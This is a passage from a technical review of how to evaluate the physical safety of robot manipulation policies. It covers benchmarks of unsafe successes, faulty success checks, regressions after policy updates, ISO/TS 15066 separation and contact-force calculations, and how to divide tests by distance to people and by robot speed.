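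The developers also ran a small hardware test in which a low-cost SO-101 arm was meant to put four kinds of packaged goods into a box. The arm succeeded in 26 of 40 rollouts, and 4 of those successes (15 percent) were unsafe. With so few rollouts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent. The arm had no force sensor, so one of the developers watched each video and checked for violations of only two of the eight kinds of limit.

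In all four unsafe successes on the real SO-101 arm, the object slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box. No simulated rollout broke the simulator's 2-centimetre slip limit. Slips on the real arm were judged visually, by a looser criterion, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Other ways to measure harm

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) designs 200 simulated tasks around hazards instead of adding limits to existing tasks. A robot may have to put a lid on a container before carrying it, or pull one dish out of crowded tableware without toppling the rest. The rules are yes-or-no formulas about the order of actions and about whether objects drop, topple or spill. Four policies trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations broke a rule in 6 to 21 percent of their successful rollouts. This is well below the RoboCasa-365 figures, but the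 rules differ so much that the comparison can't show much about which policies are safer. Two of the policies, π0 and π0.5, succeeded about equally often (32.0 and 31.8 percent) but broke a rule in 23.8 and 17.5 percent of all rollouts.

A policy can also look safe by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues tested three policies without any training on their tasks. These almost never succeeded, yet 78 to 83 percent of their rollouts were safe, and in at least half of the safe rollouts the robot never touched a relevant object. The study therefore splits the violation rate into two factors:

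$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{contact}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{contact}),$$

where "contact" means that the robot touched a relevant object at least once. For π0.5, training raised the first factor from 41 to 84 percent and cut the second from 54 to 21 percent, so the overall violation rate fell from 22.3 to 17.5 percent. For π0 the second factor also fell, but the policy acted so much more often that its overall rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 percent. Which of these rates matters depends on the question. A person choosing whether to switch the robot on needs the overall rate, while a developer who wants to know whether the policy handles objects more carefully needs the second factor.

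Inaction explains little of the safety rates in *SafeVLA-Bench*. Excluding rollouts without any contact changes the rate by at most 3.8 percentage points for any policy and group of tasks.

Peng and colleagues also included the safety rule in the instruction, in both training and testing. When the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, a rule in plain English raised the share of rollouts with contact that were safe by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies tested. For stacked objects, the same method made two of the three policies less safe.

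Their hardware test raises a more serious concern about all the simulated evidence. They ran three policies on a real Franka arm and in matching simulated scenes, with 30 rollouts in each of 12 combinations of policy and condition. Success rates in simulation correlated closely with those on the real arm (r = 0.91), but violation rates showed almost no correlation (r = 0.09). Small samples may explain part of the difference, although the success rates came from the same rollouts. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human operator judged violations on the real arm, while software judged them in simulation. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, such as knocking an object over while opening a drawer. For now, a simulated violation rate is better evidence that a type of accident can happen than of how often it will happen on a real robot.

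Unlike the two benchmarks above, *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tests robots with two arms, using eight simulated tasks such as lifting a tray and packing a box. It counts collisions and slips and measures jerk, which is how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes, but it sets no safety limits. The policy with the highest success rate on a task also scored best on the other measures in only 34 of 104 comparisons, or about a third. *RoboEval* cites this as evidence that success is a poor guide to overall quality. But with five types of policy, one picked at random would score best in about a fifth of the comparisons, so a third suggests a weak positive link between success and the other measures, much like the one on LIBERO.

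A single measure of quality would not be enough to judge these policies either. A small policy called ACT moved with the least jerk on all eight tasks but had the highest success rate on only one. When packing a box, it had a quarter of the jerk of π0.5 and succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for π0.5. Smooth movement doesn't guarantee safety, and no policy had the fewest collisions and slips on every task.

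According to *SafeVLA-Bench*, *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) converts impacts, heat and spilled liquid into damage and gives every object a health score from 0 to 100. A rollout counts as a safe completion only if every object ends with a score above 95. Unlike a fixed force limit, this method can account for the fact that 200 newtons may shatter a glass but leave a cupboard door unmarked. However, someone has to set the damage parameters for each object by hand and add a damage model to the simulator.

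### When the success label is wrong

A run counts as an unsafe success only if a program judges it successful, and these programs are sometimes wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checks of 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa365, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. They call a rollout a phantom success if the check accepts it even though the robot did not carry out the instruction, and a silent failure if the check rejects it even though the robot did.

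Their method uses a language model to read a task's instruction and the code of its success check, and to suggest situations in which the two might disagree. The model then writes a program that creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original check on it. A second model, which isn't shown the code, judges from pictures of the scene whether the robot has completed the task. The check returned the predicted verdict in 183 of the 568 suggested situations, and the picture review narrowed these to 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. Each task cost about 78 US cents in model calls. The method finds only defects that the model suggests, so there may be more.

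Forty of the defects were phantom successes. In RoboTwin 2.0, a bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it, and a computer mouse counts as placed on its stand while the gripper still holds it 21 centimetres above. In RoboCasa365, a mug counts as ready for coffee even when it is upside down under the spout. The other 21 defects were silent failures, such as a RoboDojo check that rejects a digit 8 rotated by half a turn, although it looks the same either way. The errors mostly inflate success rates in RoboCasa365 and lower them in RoboDojo, and they do both in RoboTwin 2.0.

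Song and colleagues then repaired the checks and rescored the same rollouts. On RoboTwin 2.0, five policies lost 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points over all 50 tasks. On the RoboCasa365 tasks with known defects, four policies lost 1.5 to 3.8 points and two were unaffected. On the defective RoboDojo tasks, six policies gained 0.9 to 9.1 points. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Scores on single tasks changed far more. On the bell-pressing task, the success rate of the X-VLA policy fell from 95 to 20 percent because the gripper had never touched the bell in most of the runs first counted as successes.

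Errors of this size don't account for most of the unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365. For the policy most affected there, the repaired checks overturned one success in eight. Suppose 46 percent of a policy's successes are unsafe, one success in eight is false, and all the false ones are among the unsafe. Then 38 percent of the genuine successes would still be unsafe. The safety rate over all rollouts doesn't depend on the success label, which is a good reason to report it as well.

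A faulty check can still hide harm if it ends the rollout too early. In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot stacks three blocks with a slight overhang. The check accepts the stack, so the benchmark records a success and stops the simulation. When Song and colleagues let the simulation continue, the blocks were falling within 60 milliseconds.

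## Do updates that raise average success make some slices worse?

An update that improves the average usually breaks some individual cases that used to work. Researchers have measured this for image classifiers and language models. The robot studies are smaller, and they compare whole tasks instead of runs with and without a person nearby.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that flip in the wrong direction. If $a_i$ is 1 when the old model gets case $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the same for the new model, then

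$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(1 - b_i).$$

The positive flip rate (PFR) swaps the two models. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy, so

$$\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}.$$

A 3-point gain in average success can come from 3 percent of trials changing from failure to success and none changing the other way, or from 13 percent changing to success and 10 percent to failure.

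Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Each copy classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but on 10.4 percent of the images only one copy was right. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore leave accuracy unchanged but produce about 5.2 percent negative flips, which are images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 sharply reduced the overall error rate but still caused 3 percent negative flips. For many pairs of models, the negative flip rate was about as large as the gain in accuracy.

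Giving extra weight in training to the images that the old model got right worked poorly as a remedy. With a smaller network, it lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 5.72 percent on one set of images but raised it from 7.77 to 11.07 percent on another. *Focal distillation* worked better. It penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially where the old model was right. On the first set of images, it cut negative flips to 2.35 percent and hardly changed the new model's error rate (30.47 percent, compared with 30.29 without the method). Averaging the outputs of many networks cut negative flips further, to 1.70 percent, but needed about 15 times as many parameters.

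### Later work on language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work that followed. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups found that distilling from the old model and averaging over several models also reduced negative flips in language tasks. Most of these studies covered only classification, and some of the methods need both the old and the new model in memory.

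Echterhoff and colleagues studied a common arrangement in which a developer adds a small trained component, an adapter, to a general language model for each task. When a new version of the general model comes out, the developer has to retrain the adapters. They found negative flips across a range of models and tasks, even when the retraining procedure stayed the same. They proposed training a further adapter to reduce these flips. For each word fragment, training pulls this adapter towards the new model's output if the adapter's own prediction is correct, and towards the old model's output if it is wrong. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a language-understanding test.

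*MUSCLE* also extends the idea to scores that aren't simply right or wrong. It reports the share of cases in which the score got worse and, separately, how much worse it got on average. The same method could be useful for contact forces. If an update raises the peak force in a rollout from 120 to 135 newtons and the limit is 140, the rollout still passes and there is no flip, but the developer would want to know about the increase.

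### From flips to slices

A high negative flip rate doesn't prove that any slice got worse. A slice's success rate falls only when its negative flips outnumber its positive ones. The negative flip rate combines lost cases from all slices, so a developer still has to count both kinds of flip in each slice.

Robots add a difficulty that image classifiers don't have. A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, whereas a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability $p$ from a given position. If a tester runs this policy twice and treats the runs as "old" and "new", the chance of an apparent negative flip is

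$$p(1-p),$$

or 16 percent when $p = 0.8$, although nothing has changed. A single lost success on a robot is therefore weak evidence of a regression. The tester has to repeat each starting condition several times or compare totals over a whole slice.

### A physical robot that improved on one task and slipped on another

*F4R* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that uses a policy's failures to retrain it. The policy, the VLA π0.5, controls a real tabletop arm. When it fails, a vision-language model examines the video for the first thing that went wrong. The system then rebuilds the scene in simulation, varies the conditions linked to the failure and generates successful demonstrations. It trains the policy on these and the original real recordings, continues with reinforcement learning in the rebuilt scenes, and returns the policy to the real arm.

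In the main experiment, the policy's success rate rose on all four tasks, both in familiar conditions and in the conditions where the old policy had failed. The average went from 62.5 to 93.75 percent in familiar conditions and from 26.25 to 90 percent in the others.

A separate experiment followed two tasks through two rounds of retraining, with a less even result:

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
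|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| **Average** | **62.5%** | **75%** | **92.5%** |

In the first round, average success rose by 12.5 points, while success on the cup task fell by 10. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single targeted update may expose or introduce failures that the training data don't cover. After a second round of training on the new failures, success on the cup task recovered.

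The fall is too small to support much of a conclusion. *F4R*'s protocol calls for 20 real-robot trials per task, so 60 and 50 percent would be 12 and 10 successes. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.75, so chance could easily explain the difference. The rise on the fruit task, from 13 to 20 successes, has a p-value below 0.01. Reliably detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent would take about 390 trials per policy.

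The totals also don't determine the number of negative flips. If the two policies faced the same 20 starting positions, anywhere from 2 to 10 of the old policy's 12 successes could have become failures. With 2 negative flips, the new policy would have failed from 2 positions that used to work and gained no new ones. With 10, it would have failed from 10 of the 12 positions that used to work and succeeded from all 8 that didn't. The second case would be a much bigger change for someone who had learned which cup positions the robot could handle.

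### Checking old successes before accepting an update

A developer could try to prevent regressions by rejecting any update that makes a known case worse. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Drives Reuse*, built such a check into UniCraft, a system for robot-use agents. These agents are general vision-language models that control a robot by writing short programs. An update to UniCraft changes its shared library of robot skills or the guidance on how to use them, but not the model's weights. All tests were in simulation.

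After each batch of 150 rollouts, a language model reads the results and proposes a revision. The system then reruns selected cases, including recent failures, related cases and some that previously succeeded. It accepts the revision if the success rate falls on none of these cases and rises on at least one. It can also accept a revision that leaves the success rates unchanged but needs fewer steps. Wang and colleagues chose this rule so that gains on one task could not offset losses on another. The system rejected about 60 percent of proposed revisions.

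Even so, the paper reports that accepted revisions can cause regressions. Its example is the agent based on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 16 multi-step kitchen tasks that it had never practised, the agent succeeded in 23.75 percent of rollouts after the first pass through the training tasks, 17.50 percent after the second and 21.25 percent after the third. Its average on all the kitchen tests hid this decline, rising by at least 3 points over the same period because the agent improved on kitchen tasks that it had practised.

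This decline may also be noise. Each percentage is based on 80 rollouts, so the agent succeeded 19, 14 and 17 times. If the rollouts were independent, a drop from 19 to 14 could easily happen by chance. The rollouts were five repeats of each of 16 fixed cases, so the totals vary somewhat less than they would with independent trials, but the evidence for a real regression is still weak.

Such a check will probably still miss regressions because it covers only selected cases, and an update can damage others. The paper suggests that the language model proposing the revisions also contributes to the problem because it can't process all the evidence at once. It works from summaries before reading full records, so it may misjudge what caused a failure.

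Running each case only a few times is another weakness. Suppose an update lowers the true success rate on one case from 60 to 50 percent, and the tester runs each version three times. The new version will do at least as well as the old one, and so pass the check, about 56 percent of the time. If the true success rate instead stays at 50 percent, the new version will still look worse about 34 percent of the time.

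### Why would an update damage something that worked?

One cause is forgetting. When a developer trains a neural network further on new examples, it can lose abilities that it learned from the old ones. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and the usual protection is to keep some of the old examples in the training data. F4R does this in both stages. During reinforcement learning, for instance, it minimises

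$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{real}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is low when the policy does well in the rebuilt scenes and $L_{\text{real}}$ is low when it imitates the original real recordings.

Yu and colleagues tested this protection by removing the real recordings from both stages. Average success in familiar conditions fell from 93.75 to 85 percent, a larger drop than in the failure conditions, where it fell from 90 to 86.25 percent. They conclude that the real data mainly prevent forgetting. That is plausible, but even without real data, the retrained policy did much better in familiar conditions than the original policy, which scored 62.5 percent. So on average it learned less without the recordings, but this experiment doesn't show that it lost an ability it already had. The difference in familiar conditions, 75 versus 68 successes out of 80, could also be chance.

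Keeping old examples protects a rare slice only if enough of them come from that slice. In its first training stage, F4R uses about ten simulated samples for every real one. If 4 percent of the real recordings had a person nearby, as in the invented update, they would make up less than 0.4 percent of the training mix. The policy could get worse near people while the total loss barely changed.

A neural network can forget because it uses the same weights in different situations. An update that helps the arm reach into a cupboard can also alter how it moves beside someone's hand. Shared program code creates a similar risk. In UniCraft with GPT-6 Astra as the agent, an estimated 81 to 96 percent of rollouts use the function that moves the arm, depending on the benchmark. A revision to that function can therefore affect most rollouts, including those on tasks the developer didn't test.

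The training objective is also an average. It rewards a lower total error, largely regardless of which cases the error comes from. This is why the two copies of ResNet-152 could be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

Finally, the training signal may not account for harm. F4R's reinforcement learning rewards task success, and UniCraft evaluates revisions by success and then by the number of steps. If a revision saved steps by pushing a glass aside, UniCraft would count it as an improvement unless the benchmark's success check included the glass. Success and harm can also rise together, as they did when Peng and colleagues trained π0 on ManiGuard's tasks.

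### A safer policy with a lower success rate

Developers can include harm in the training signal. *SafeVLA-Bench* tested this on LIBERO's Spatial tasks by further training π0.5 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two examples. The preferences came from the benchmark's own safety labels.

The safety rate rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Average success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. Per 1,000 rollouts, 58 fewer had a safety violation and 8 more failed.

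A developer who accepts an update only if success doesn't fall would reject this policy and keep the one that breaks safety limits more often. Tolerating a fall of one point would let the developer accept this policy, but also one with the same success rate and more violations, because neither rule is based on the safety rate.

The size of the trade-off is uncertain. If each run used the benchmark's usual 200 rollouts, the rise in safety is about twice its standard error and the fall in success is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the safety gain is better supported. Both results come from one policy on one group of simulated tasks, with no people in the scenes.

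### Has this happened near people?

None of these studies measured a physical robot that improved on average but became more dangerous near people. F4R comes closest, because it retrained a policy and tested it again on a real arm. But it compared success by task, without a separate harm rate for trials with someone nearby. UniCraft and the *SafeVLA-Bench* training study ran in simulation.

The studies make such a regression plausible, since an update can make a policy fail where it previously succeeded and training can fail to account for harm. But they don't estimate how often this happens, and evaluations of the usual size would probably miss it. Reliably detecting the hypothetical update's fourfold rise in harmful events near people would take about 860 rollouts per policy with a person nearby, compared with the 20 trials per task in F4R.

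## How should tests be divided by distance to people and by speed?

In the invented update, a person was either near the robot or not. A real test needs a finer division, by both distance and speed. An arm that passes someone's hand at 10 centimetres per second may do no harm, but at a metre per second it could injure them. The faster movement is harmless if the person is across the room.

Giving each combination of distance band and speed band its own slice groups together the dangerous rollouts, in which a person is close and the arm is moving fast. Separate slices for distance and for speed would dilute them. Suppose a person is within half a metre in 1,000 rollouts, the arm moves faster than half a metre per second in 1,000, and both are true in 100. If an update raises the rate of hard contacts in those 100 from 0 to 20 percent and changes nothing else, the rate in each of the larger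 slices rises by only 2 percentage points.

### How far away must a person be for the robot to stop in time?

ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification behind the 140-newton limit, describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, two of which help define slices. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough from people to stop before it touches anyone. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within limits on force and pressure for each part of the body.

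According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 adopts the contact limits unchanged in its Annex M. The revision also no longer describes robots themselves as collaborative, only particular applications, which fits the idea of judging a policy by situation.

The 2016 specification calculates the protective separation distance as

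$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- $C$ is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

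Take a person who walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$ and a robot that moves towards the person at speed $v_r$. If the robot reacts after $T_r$ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate for $T_s$ seconds, the first three terms are

$$S_h + S_r + S_s = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s .$$

For a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, the result is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres. A slower robot that brakes equally hard also stops sooner:

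| Robot speed | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking time | 0.075 s | 0.15 s | 0.3 s |
| Person's movement | 28.0 cm | 40.0 cm | 64.0 cm |
| Robot's movement before braking | 2.5 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.9 cm | 3.8 cm | 15.0 cm |
| **Distance needed, before allowances** | **31.4 cm** | **48.8 cm** | **89.0 cm** |

Most of the distance comes from the person's own walking, so the reaction time is important. If it were 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, the robot moving at 1 m/s would need another 52 centimetres.

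A VLA on its own takes much longer than 0.1 seconds to react. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured 243 milliseconds for π0.5 to compute one batch of actions. Their simulated robot then carries out eight actions at 20 per second before it uses a new batch. That takes 0.4 seconds, and a person can walk 64 centimetres in that time. A robot with a separate safety system may still stop in time, and the tester can then use that system's reaction time. For a robot without one, the tester should use the policy's own delay.

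### A slice table

The three distances could serve as cell boundaries in a table. Each entry assumes the highest speed and the shortest distance in its cell, with the person walking straight at the robot.

| Distance to the person | Robot up to 0.25 m/s | 0.25–0.5 m/s | 0.5–1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.9 m | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| 0.5–0.9 m | can stop | can stop | may hit |
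| 0.35–0.5 m | can stop | may hit | may hit |
| Less than 0.35 m | may hit | may hit | may hit |

These boundaries leave out the last three terms of the formula. If the sensors need an allowance of 20 centimetres, every distance in the table goes up by 20 centimetres.

In a "can stop" cell, the tester checks whether the robot detects the person and stops, so any contact is a failure. In a "may hit" cell, the robot can hit the person even if detection and braking work perfectly, so the tester has to measure how hard it hits.

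The tester decides where the person stands, but the policy sets the robot's speed. A policy that slows down near people has fewer rollouts in the fast column, and it would get no credit for this if the tester compared only the contact rates within that column. It is better to define the slices by what the tester controls, such as the person's path and any speed cap, and to report how often the robot enters each "may hit" cell. Peng and colleagues similarly split the violation rate into the chance of contact and the chance of a violation given contact.

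One rollout can also pass through several cells. At the moment of contact the distance is zero, and the robot may already have slowed down. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance how to assign contacts to cells, for example by counting each contact in the cell the robot occupied half a second earlier.

### How mass and contact area change the limits

The "may hit" cells need a speed limit derived from the force a person can tolerate. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the derivation in ISO/TS 15066, which treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot and the body part have effective masses $m_R$ and $m_H$, and the tissue is a spring of stiffness $k$. The robot arrives at speed $v$ relative to the person.

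The tissue is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$, and the kinetic energy lost by then is

$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 .$$

The spring has stored this energy. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so setting the two equal at the highest tolerable force gives the speed limit

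$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}} .$$

Whether the arm bounces off afterwards makes no difference to the limit, because the force has already peaked.

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. It gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, more than the forearm itself weighs, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. Consider an invented arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts. With a 1-kilogram load its effective mass is 9 kilograms, and with a 5-kilogram load it is 13. If something holds the person's forearm in place, such as the cupboard frame in the mug example, the forearm cannot move away and $m_H$ is in effect infinite. The speed limits, relative to the first case, are:

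| | 1 kg load | 5 kg load |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm free to move | 100% | 97% |
| Forearm pinned | 43% | 35% |

The heavier load barely changes the limit when the forearm can move, but lowers it by about a sixth when the forearm is pinned. Pinning matters far more than the load. At the same speed, the robot with the lighter load presses 2.3 times as hard on a pinned forearm as on a free one. Testing only collisions with a free forearm would miss the dangerous case, so "pinned" and "free" should be separate slices. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 sets different force limits for brief and sustained contact but doesn't change the masses when a body part is trapped. They recommend using the infinite-mass version then.

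Contact area matters because the specification also limits pressure. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest tolerable pressure and $A$ the contact area, the force limit is $F_{\max} = A\,p_{\max}$, so halving the area halves both the permitted force and the permitted speed. This holds only while pressure is the tighter limit, since a very wide pad can exceed the limit on total force while staying within the pressure limit. The edge of a gripper finger and a padded forearm should have separate slices even at the same speed, and a held object can also change the contact area.

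Dividing every "may hit" cell by body part, pinning and contact area would produce too many slices. A tester could instead calculate the speed limit for each possible contact and group moments by actual speed as a fraction of that limit, for example below half, from half to the full limit, and above it. A slow push against a trapped hand would then be in the same slice as a faster bump against a free forearm if both were equally close to their limits.

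The calculation has weaknesses. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and on the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the standard estimate was often too cautious but missed hazards in some postures, so testers should record the joint angles too. The force and pressure limits come largely from a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that acceptable limits depend on who is exposed, and that clamping and sharp objects need further criteria. A robot in a care home probably shouldn't use limits based on healthy adults.

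### What happens near simulated hands?

No robot benchmark discussed here has a table like this one. *LIBERO-Safety* comes closest because two of its task groups involve simulated people. In the interaction group, the robot works alongside a person. The first level uses a standard scene, the second shifts the person and the objects, and the third rewords the instruction. In the hand-avoidance group, the robot has to move around a hand holding an object. The hand stays still at the first level and moves at the second. At the third, both the hand's posture and the object are new to the policy.

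The eight policies trained on collision-free demonstrations from the first two levels. Each result below is based on 150 rollouts: five tasks, ten starting states and three training runs. Contact with a forbidden object or excessive gripper force ends the rollout and counts as a failure. These are the success rates of four of the stronger policies:

| | Interaction: standard | Interaction: shifted | Interaction: reworded | Hand: still | Hand: moving | Hand: new |
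|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7% | 85.3% | 73.3% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0% | 80.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| VLA-JEPA | 81.3% | 83.3% | 59.3% | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

All four did worse at avoiding hands than at working alongside a person. But the levels are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Seven of the eight policies succeeded more often with a moving hand than with a still one, perhaps because each level has its own five tasks and those at the second level are easier. None of the levels specifies a distance or a speed.

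GR00T N1.6 has a higher average than OpenVLA-OFT over all twelve combinations of task group and level (56.7 versus 54.1 percent), but it succeeded in fewer rollouts around a still hand (50.7 versus 61.3 percent). GR00T N1.6 did better than OpenVLA-OFT around moving and new hands, so their hand-avoidance averages are almost the same (51.8 and 51.6 percent).

The 10.7-point difference looks real for the 50 starting states tested, but it may not hold for other still hands. Every training run was tested on the same 50 states, and the results varied by only 0.9 to 2.5 points between runs. If the 150 rollouts had been independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 21.8 points worse to 0.5 points better, which just includes zero.

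The difference also may not be one of safety, since a failure can be a collision or just an unfinished task. Around new hands, for example, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of rollouts and collided in 10.0 percent, so nearly 39 percent failed without a collision. GR00T N1.6 could have failed more often around still hands because it hesitated more. A developer would need its collision rate around still hands before rejecting the model.

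A conventional motion planner with exact information about the scene succeeded in 87.0 percent of the same new-hand tasks and never collided, so most of these tasks can be done safely. Training data also make a large difference. π0.5 collided in 60.3 percent of rollouts when *LIBERO-Safety* trained it on demonstrations without obstacles.

### A change of camera angle

*LIBERO-Safety* also reports success and collisions rising together, similar to the pattern in the invented update. It tested π0.5 among stationary objects on a table, with no person in the scene. When the camera position changed from the usual one, success rose from 58.0 to 60.7 percent and collisions rose from 2.7 to 4.7 percent.

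The number of rollouts isn't stated, but the percentages fit 300 per condition and don't fit 150. On that assumption, the policy collided in 8 rollouts with the usual camera and 14 with the new one. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap widely:

| | Usual camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 58.0% (52–63%) | 60.7% (55–66%) |
| Collisions | 2.7% (1.4–5.2%) | 4.7% (2.8–7.7%) |

The data do not establish either rise. Reliably detecting a rise in collisions from 2.7 to 4.7 percent would take about 1,400 rollouts per camera position. Rearranging the objects had a larger effect, raising collisions to 6.3 percent and lowering success to 56.3 percent. On the same assumption, that is 19 collisions compared with 8 (p ≈ 0.05). This is only weak evidence because it was the largest of six changes tested.

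### Moving obstacles

A person walking past a robot is a moving obstacle, and a policy that avoids stationary objects may not avoid moving ones. The evidence so far comes from tests with objects rather than people. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built SafeLIBERO by adding household objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. They placed the obstacle either near the target object or directly in the robot's path, and ran 50 rollouts of each version, 1,600 in total. π0.5 succeeded in 57.8 percent of rollouts, but only 17.1 percent of rollouts were free of collisions, so at least 70 percent of the successes included a collision.

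Park and colleagues added a third version in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They used it to test two safety filters for π0.5. Such a filter changes the policy's commands as little as possible while keeping the robot clear of obstacles. If $h_t$ is the clearance at step $t$, the filter requires

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 20 steps per second, a robot 30 centimetres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 0.6 m/s, but at 5 centimetres it may approach at only 0.1 m/s. The filter thus ties speed to distance, much as the separation formula does.

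The simpler filter locates the obstacle once, at the start of the rollout. Park and colleagues' own filter tracks every object at every step and uses the policy's internal signals to work out which one it means to pick up. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, these are the shares of rollouts with a collision:

| | Still, near the target | Still, in the path | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.6% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
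| Obstacle located once | 17.8% | 23.9% | 70.8% |
| Objects tracked at every step | 23.6% | 31.3% | 26.9% |

The filter that located the obstacle only once worked better with stationary obstacles, partly because it received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator, but it barely helped with moving ones. If obstacles moved in 10 percent of a test's rollouts and the rest were split evenly between the two stationary versions, this filter would have the lower overall collision rate (25.8 compared with 27.4 percent), even though its collision rate with moving obstacles is 2.6 times the other filter's. A developer who compared only the averages would therefore choose it.

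The problem with moving obstacles did not show up in success rates. Without a filter, π0.5 succeeded in 69.4 percent of rollouts with a moving obstacle, compared with 55.0 and 57.8 percent in the two stationary versions. The obstacle may have moved out of the way in some of the successful rollouts.

These obstacles are easier to avoid than people. Park and colleagues deliberately made them slower than the arm so that a good filter could avoid them. They also follow a fixed path, whereas a person might reach for a towel. Both filters protect only the robot's hand. In the mug example, the robot's forearm pinned the person's wrist, which neither filter is designed to prevent. On real robots, Hu and colleagues and *LIBERO-Safety* have shown filtered policies avoiding objects that the unfiltered ones hit, but these demonstrations don't give a collision rate.

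### Running a policy faster

A developer can make a robot work faster by sending it the policy's commands at a higher rate than in the demonstrations. None of these benchmarks varies the robot's speed in this way, so they can't show how harm would change with speed, though the formulas give a first estimate.

In the collision model, peak force is proportional to speed. A bump that peaks at 120 newtons would peak at 144 if the robot moved 1.2 times as fast, which is over the 140-newton limit. Raising the speed from 0.5 to 1 m/s increases the robot's stopping distance from 49 to 89 centimetres. If the robot still finishes its tasks, its success rate would not reflect the higher force or the longer stopping distance.

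The policy may also compute commands too slowly to keep up with the robot. At twice the usual rate, the robot in Park and colleagues' experiments would carry out eight commands in 0.2 seconds, before π0.5 could compute the next eight. The robot would have to wait or act for longer on an old camera image. A useful test would repeat the same starting positions at playback rates of, say, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original, and report contact forces and stopping distances for each. Playback rate is a cleaner basis for slices than the speed the robot reaches, because the tester controls it.

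### Who decides which slice a moment belongs to?

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can calculate distances and speeds exactly, but in a laboratory researchers have to measure them. The relevant distance is the shortest one between any part of the robot and any part of the person, because measuring from gripper to chest would miss an elbow next to a hand. The relevant speed is how fast the robot and the person approach each other. The robot's joint sensors give its position and speed, and motion capture or depth cameras can locate the person.

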